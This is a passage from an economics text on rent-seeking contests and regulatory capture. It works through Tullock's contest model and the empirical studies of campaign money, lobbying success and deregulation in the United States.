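If there are *n* identical firms, then *y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Each firm spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $4 million |
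| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |
| 100 | $990,000 | $99 million | $10,000 |

With two firms each spending 25 million dollars, another million would raise a firm's chance of winning from 50 percent to just under 51 percent. That increase is worth slightly less than a million, so neither firm spends the extra money. Posner's assumption of full dissipation is nearly right for his ten firms, which would spend 90 percent of the prize, but badly wrong for two firms, which would spend only half of it.

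This analysis applies when each firm wants the prize for itself. If the five firms instead lobby for a rule that would benefit all of them, each is tempted to free ride on the others' spending.

Tullock also considered contests in which spending has a larger effect on the chance of winning. Suppose the chances are proportional to the cube of spending, so that a firm that spends twice as much as its rival is eight times as likely to win. For two firms and a prize of 100 million dollars, the same method gives spending of 75 million each, or 150 million in total. Results like this led to the idea that rivals can be expected to spend more together than the prize is worth.

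Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that this is a mistake. A firm that spent 75 million dollars for an even chance of 100 million would lose 25 million on average, so it would do better to stay out. But then its rival could win with a tiny sum, and the firm would profit by coming back in. No fixed amount is stable, so each firm has to vary its spending unpredictably. Neither firm can expect to lose money, since each can always spend nothing. Their combined expected profit is the prize minus their expected spending. Since this cannot be negative, they do not spend more than the prize on average.

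Rivals in a particular contest can still spend more in total than the prize is worth. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, studied the extreme case in which the highest spender always wins. Total spending exceeds the prize in half of such contests when there are two rivals, and in 44 percent when there are very many.

In laboratory contests for a prize of 8 dollars, the economists Millner and Pratt found that pairs of players spent 56 percent of the prize when each player's chance of winning equalled their share of total spending. The theory predicts 50 percent. When chances depended on the cube of spending, the players spent 84 percent, well below the 150 percent that the mistaken calculation gives. Baye and colleagues took this second result as support for their own solution.

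Players in such experiments may spend too much because they enjoy winning, want to beat the others, make mistakes or have biased judgement, according to the economist Roman Sheremeta. Overconfidence could have the same effect in politics. Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, finds that rivals who overrate the effect of their own spending can together spend more than the prize is worth, though very overconfident rivals may spend less. The proof that rivals do not overspend on average assumes that they judge their chances correctly.

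### Why people spend so little on politics

In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was then about 200 million dollars, while the government's spending and regulations were worth hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found a similar gap a generation later. Campaigns for the 2000 elections raised about 3 billion dollars, while the federal government spent 2 trillion that year.

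Some comparisons between political contributions and the value of government favours exaggerate the gap. Defence firms and their employees gave 13.2 million dollars in 2000, and the government spent 134 billion on defence contracts, but most of that money paid for making the weapons and was not rent. The sugar industry is a better example. It contributed 192,000 dollars in 1985, and a later official study estimated that sugar policy moved 1.1 billion dollars a year from consumers to producers and processors. In Tullock's simple contest, two equal rivals would spend 550 million dollars between them competing for one year of that transfer.

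Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most people who give to campaigns do so because they care about politics, much as they might give to a charity, rather than as an investment. About 2.4 of the 3 billion dollars came from individuals, who gave around 115 dollars each. Companies and unions give through political action committees, and only 4 percent of those committees' contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit. In elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000, campaign spending grew roughly in line with people's incomes. Once the researchers accounted for income, the size of the state's budget made no difference, although a bigger budget should attract more money if donors want a share of it.

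They also doubted that contributions buy much. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress, and in about three quarters of the estimates contributions had no significant effect or seemed to move votes away from the donor's position. In their own analysis of how often members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, changes in the contributions a member received made no detectable difference to that member's votes. If contributions do buy little, that would help explain why groups give so little.

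This does not fit every case. One of the studies they cite estimated that the 1985 sugar subsidy, which survived by 267 votes to 146, would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's contributions. Donors might also want to influence committees, which can rewrite or drop a bill before anyone votes.

Interest groups spend far more on lobbying than on campaign contributions. In 1997 and 1998 they spent $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what their committees gave to candidates. Bloomberg Government put the total for 2025 at about $5.3 billion. Such totals are imprecise because a lobbying firm and its client may both report the same money, according to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*. Even $5.3 billion is less than 0.02 percent of American output, far below the share that Krueger's figures would imply for India or Turkey.

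The figures differ partly because they include different things. A lobbying register does not list idle factories, surplus wholesalers or extra airline service. Those are costs of competing for shares of a rent after the government has created it, and they could be large even where firms spent very little to get the restriction. The American totals cover only political spending, and they suggest that it uses up a small part of the rents at stake. By 1993, according to Henderson, Tullock had tentatively come to a similar view, that spending on rent seeking in democracies is not very large.

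Economists have suggested several reasons why rivals might spend less than the simple contest predicts. Alex Dickson's list includes dislike of risk, differences in how much each rival values the prize, uncertainty about the number of rivals, and the difficulties of seeking a rent as a group. An industry also has little reason to spend heavily when hardly anyone is spending against it.

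## Why industry is expected to win, and how often it does

The capture argument combines what Olson wrote about groups with the idea that government favours are worth paying for. It has four premises:

1. Regulation can create rents. Tullock and Krueger both started from this, and Stigler listed the ways an industry can get them.
2. An industry can organize to seek those rents. This comes from Olson's argument about small groups.
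3. The public cannot organize to stop it, and mostly does not know what is going on. Olson explained the lack of organization. The economist Anthony Downs had explained the ignorance in 1957: one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter has little reason to study policy.
4. Officials favour people who can offer them organized support. Stigler made this the centre of his theory.

If all four hold, regulation will usually serve the industry. This does not depend on Tullock's claim that rivals use up much of the rent in competing for it. Even if the firms in the invented example got their rule for almost nothing, the households would still lose $110 million a year.

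### How Stigler joined the premises

Stigler argued that industries often seek rules rather than money because a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, while a rule that keeps newcomers out lets the existing firms keep the gain. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries may also want the government to fix prices or hold back competing products, as butter producers wanted with margarine.

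Voters fail to block favours to industry because they cannot vote on each one separately. A traveller chooses between the train and the plane every time he buys a ticket, but a referendum on every such question would be too expensive, so voters elect representatives who decide hundreds of questions. A representative who turns down ten large industries gives all ten a reason to fund his opponent. He cannot make up for this with the votes of people who dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary navy shipyards, because few of them care enough about any one of these to vote on it.

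Parties need votes and resources, including between elections. An industry can make contributions, help raise funds, employ party workers and pay for campaigns to win over the public.

Stigler was much less sure how an industry gets its own members to pay for this. He wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour and could offer only "plausible conjectures", for example that a more concentrated industry can put more into a campaign. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising, but saw significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

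### Trucks and licences

Stigler's best-known test concerns American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because they were losing short-haul freight to trucks, while farmers wanted high limits because they used trucks. The public had to pay for damaged roads. Stigler therefore expected higher limits in states where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (since trucks competed less with railroads over long distances) and where the roads were better.

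All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits among the 48 states. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the factors accounted for only a quarter of the variation. Stigler described all three as statistically significant, but road quality was not significant for six-wheel trucks in his own table.

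This is reasonable evidence that rules follow economic interests, but not that industries capture their own regulators, because the regulated industry was trucking and the railroads were using the rules against it. The effect of road quality also fits the older view that states were protecting the public's roads.

Stigler also looked at when states began to license 11 occupations, including barbers, lawyers and veterinarians. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members, and so more votes, and if more of them worked in large cities, where they would be easier to organize. When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities had a clear effect, but he could detect no effect of size. That fits Olson's emphasis on organization over numbers, although the results for single occupations were weak, and Stigler called them "not robust".

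A comparison of professions in 1960 suggests that opposition also affects which ones become licensed. In the licensed professions, an average of about 40 percent of members worked for an employer, compared with almost 90 percent in the unlicensed ones. Employers have good reason to fight licensing because it makes their staff scarcer and more expensive, whereas a dentist's patients each lose too little to fight it.

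### The firms against the households

Tullock's simple contest, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, can show how much free riding matters. In *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990) applied this kind of analysis to groups competing for something that every member of the winning side enjoys.

A member deciding whether to give another dollar counts only his own gain, though the dollar helps everyone on his side. He will give it only if his side has spent less than he would choose to spend alone. The whole side therefore ends up spending what a single member would. If everyone on both sides has the same amount at stake, each side wins half the time, however many members it has. Leininger (2002), in *Contests over Public Goods*, explains that when a new member contributes, the others cut back by the same amount.

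When stakes differ within a side, only the member with the most at stake pays. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, work out what happens when the two sides' largest stakes also differ. Let *v*₁ be the largest individual stake on the first side and *v*₂ the largest on the second, and let *x* and *y* be what the two sides spend. Each side follows the same stopping rule as a firm in Tullock's contest:

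*v*₁ × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1 and *v*₂ × *x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives *x*/*y* = *v*₁/*v*₂, so each side spends in proportion to its stake. From this it follows that:

first side's chance of winning = *v*₁/(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

total spending = *v*₁*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

The table applies these formulas to the invented example. In the last row, a company in another industry also stands to lose 10 million dollars a year from the rule.

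| | Firms' stake | Opponents' stake | Chance that the firms win | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side acts as one body | $100 million | $110 million | 48% | $52 million |
| Only the firms free ride | $20 million | $110 million | 15% | $17 million |
| Both sides free ride | $20 million | $11 | almost 100% | about $11 |
| Both free ride, but one company also opposes the rule | $20 million | $10 million | 67% | $6.7 million |

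If each side could act as one body, the households would be slightly more likely to win. When both sides free ride, the households' chance of winning falls to about one in 1.8 million. Cooperation among the firms would make almost no difference, because 100 million dollars against 11 gives practically the same result as 20 million against 11. The industry wins mainly because the households do not organize, and a single determined opponent would change the odds far more than better organization among the firms would.

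Capture can therefore be very cheap, which is one possible answer to Tullock's question about why there is so little money in American politics. It also means that we cannot tell from an industry's low spending whether it has little influence or no opponents. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* shows more generally that total spending on a contest of this kind is less than the average contender's stake. In the example, the average stake across all the households and firms is about 21 dollars.

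The model leaves out a campaign's fixed costs, such as an office and a lobbyist's salary, so nobody could buy a regulation for 11 dollars in practice. But if an effective campaign costs 5 million dollars, as in the earlier example, one of the firms will still pay for it and win unopposed.

The result that group size makes no difference also depends on the details of the model. Leininger notes that when Riaz and colleagues let people weigh the collective good against other things they could buy, they found that total spending rises with group size. The model also leaves out voting, which is a more serious problem because votes are the main thing the households have to offer.

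### A regulator who also needs votes

The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman brought voters back into the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, the regulator wants as much political support as possible. Support rises with the industry's profits and falls as consumers pay more, so the regulator looks for the price at which a further increase would lose as much support as it gained.

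Suppose that each household in the example keeps cutting back by 2 units a year for every extra dollar on the price:

| Price | Firms' yearly gain | Households' yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | nothing | nothing |
| $11 | $100 million | $110 million |
| $12 | $160 million | $200 million |
| $13 | $180 million | $270 million |

The firms would prefer a price of 13 dollars, because above that they would lose too many sales. But raising the price from 12 to 13 dollars earns them only 20 million more and costs households another 70 million. A regulator who cares half as much about a dollar lost by households as about a dollar gained by firms would allow 12 dollars and refuse 13. Even one who cared very little about households would stop slightly short of 13, because the last cent earns the firms almost nothing.

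Capture is then a matter of degree, and an industry rarely gets everything it wants. Based on this model, Peltzman expected regulation mainly in industries that would otherwise be highly competitive or close to monopolies, because people would press hardest for it there. In a highly competitive industry, the price is close to cost, and a small increase gives firms nearly as much as it takes from households. A small cut from near the monopoly price helps households a great deal and barely hurts the firms.

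The model is more realistic than one in which an industry simply buys its regulator, but it is harder to refute. Without a separate measure of households' political weight, any price between 10 and 13 dollars would fit some assumption about how much the regulator cares about them.

### Where industry should do worse

Olson expected particular industries to have outsized power over questions that matter mainly to them, such as a tariff on their product. He did not expect the same of business as a whole, so winning or losing a fight over the general rate of corporation tax would not be evidence for or against his theory.

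Laws that impose costs on one industry to benefit the general public are harder for the theory to explain. The United States passed many of them in the 1960s and 1970s, though there would be hardly any if only organized groups got their way. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), credited political entrepreneurs, who take up the cause of people who have not organized themselves. Ralph Nader's campaign against unsafe cars, for example, helped to bring about the federal car safety law of 1966. Politicians and campaigners may do this for votes, fame or conviction, so they can act without contributions from millions of people. They still need the public's attention, which is easier to get after a scandal or a disaster.

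Wilson's explanation is convincing for individual cases, but it is hard to predict when such a person will appear or succeed. It also leaves open what happens once the public loses interest. In his chapter of *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Peltzman argues that industries often, "perhaps mainly", resist new regulation but usually play a prominent part in running it afterwards. His examples of resistance include the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. On this account, Stigler was wrong that industries usually acquire their regulation, but closer to the truth about whom it ends up serving.

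### Who wins in Washington

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, found little connection between money and success in American lobbying. They followed 98 issues between 1998 and 2002, chosen at random from those that lobbyists were working on in the federal government, and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, counted 214 opposing or separate sides among the 98 issues.

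About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. The side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to chance.

These results count against the idea that the richest lobby can buy the policy it wants. They are weaker evidence against capture theory, because most of the contests were not between an industry and an unorganized public. Many had large companies on both sides, or companies and citizen groups on the same side. For example, telephone companies paid for an entire campaign to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone service and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to support it, but the campaign failed.

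Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*, used the same 98 issues to examine how business did against different opponents. Most business campaigns met opposition, and when they did, business was less likely than citizen groups to get what it wanted. Penn State's summary of the research, *Businesses don't always get what they want* (2015), puts business's chances against citizen groups and other competitors at roughly equal over the full period, and at only about a quarter over a shorter one. When nobody opposed it, business did much better than other unopposed groups. The summary gives funding for the Army's CH-47 helicopter as an example of a technical request that draws little opposition.

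This pattern is to be expected when groups compete, because one serious opponent makes a large difference. But business was unopposed on only nine of the issues, so the evidence for its advantage is thin. The sample also contained very few issues that would privately benefit particular companies, which capture theory is mainly about. Hojnacki and colleagues acknowledge that a sample with more regulatory issues would have included more such cases.

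Some victories over business did not last. Citizen groups had won on the estate tax and a nuclear waste storage site by 2000, but business had prevailed on both by 2002.

A study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page seems to show the opposite. They compared policy outcomes on about 2,000 opinion poll questions with the positions of leading interest groups and industries. According to Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), the groups' positions predicted the outcomes much better than public opinion did.

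Part of the reason may be that many of these groups wanted policy to stay the same. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that they succeeded 74 percent of the time when they opposed a change, but barely more than half the time when they wanted one. Most proposals fail anyway, so success in opposing one is not always a sign of influence. The study also left out all environmental, consumer and civil rights groups, so it provides little evidence of how industry fares against organized opponents. Still, an industry that already has a favourable rule only needs to block its repeal, which is easier in a political system where change is difficult.

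Money may also help in ways comparing budgets does not reveal. McKay (2013), in *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy*, used a large survey of lobbyists and found that wealthier groups did not necessarily succeed more. Lobbyists did better if they had more experience in government and worked in more venues, both of which a rich organization can more easily afford.

European results are mixed as well. *When and why does business lose* finds that business has quite limited success in European Union lawmaking and that its success depends on the level of conflict. *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy*, which covers six issues, finds that groups with more money were more likely to succeed, as were groups with public opinion on their side.

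### When industries lost their protection

Deregulation is a harder test because the industries were already organized and had favourable rules. In 1978, Congress voted to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over fares and routes, although most large airlines had opposed this. Senator Edward Kennedy had held hearings that drew attention to airlines flying only within California or Texas. The board did not control their fares, and they charged much less for similar distances. Kennedy was acting as one of Wilson's political entrepreneurs, taking up the cause of passengers who had no strong lobby.

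Trucking is harder for capture theory to explain than the airlines, because trucking companies and their unionized workers were still benefiting from regulation. A defender of the theory can argue that the airlines had little left to protect, because they had spent their rents on extra service.

Peltzman saw the trucking industry defeat an earlier attempt at deregulation. In 1971 he was on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, working on a plan to let trucks and railroads compete more freely. The Republican leader in the House called a meeting and told those working on the plan to drop it. Most House members had some truckers and a branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, in their districts, and the lobbying against the plan had frightened many members. The railroads and the companies that shipped goods would have gained from the plan, but neither lobbied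 actively for it.

The Republican leader was Gerald Ford, who as president a few years later told one of his economic advisers to make transport deregulation the council's highest priority and have a bill ready within 18 months. According to Peltzman, every item on the 1971 agenda was law within five years of that conversation.

Truckers were no harder to organize than before, and their customers were not much easier to organize. Peltzman thinks the government now had more to lose by leaving things alone. Inflation was rising, so politicians wanted to point to an industry with falling prices. The government had also taken over the bankrupt Penn Central railroad and was losing billions of dollars on it. Peltzman admits that economists still have no good theory of when regulation begins or ends.
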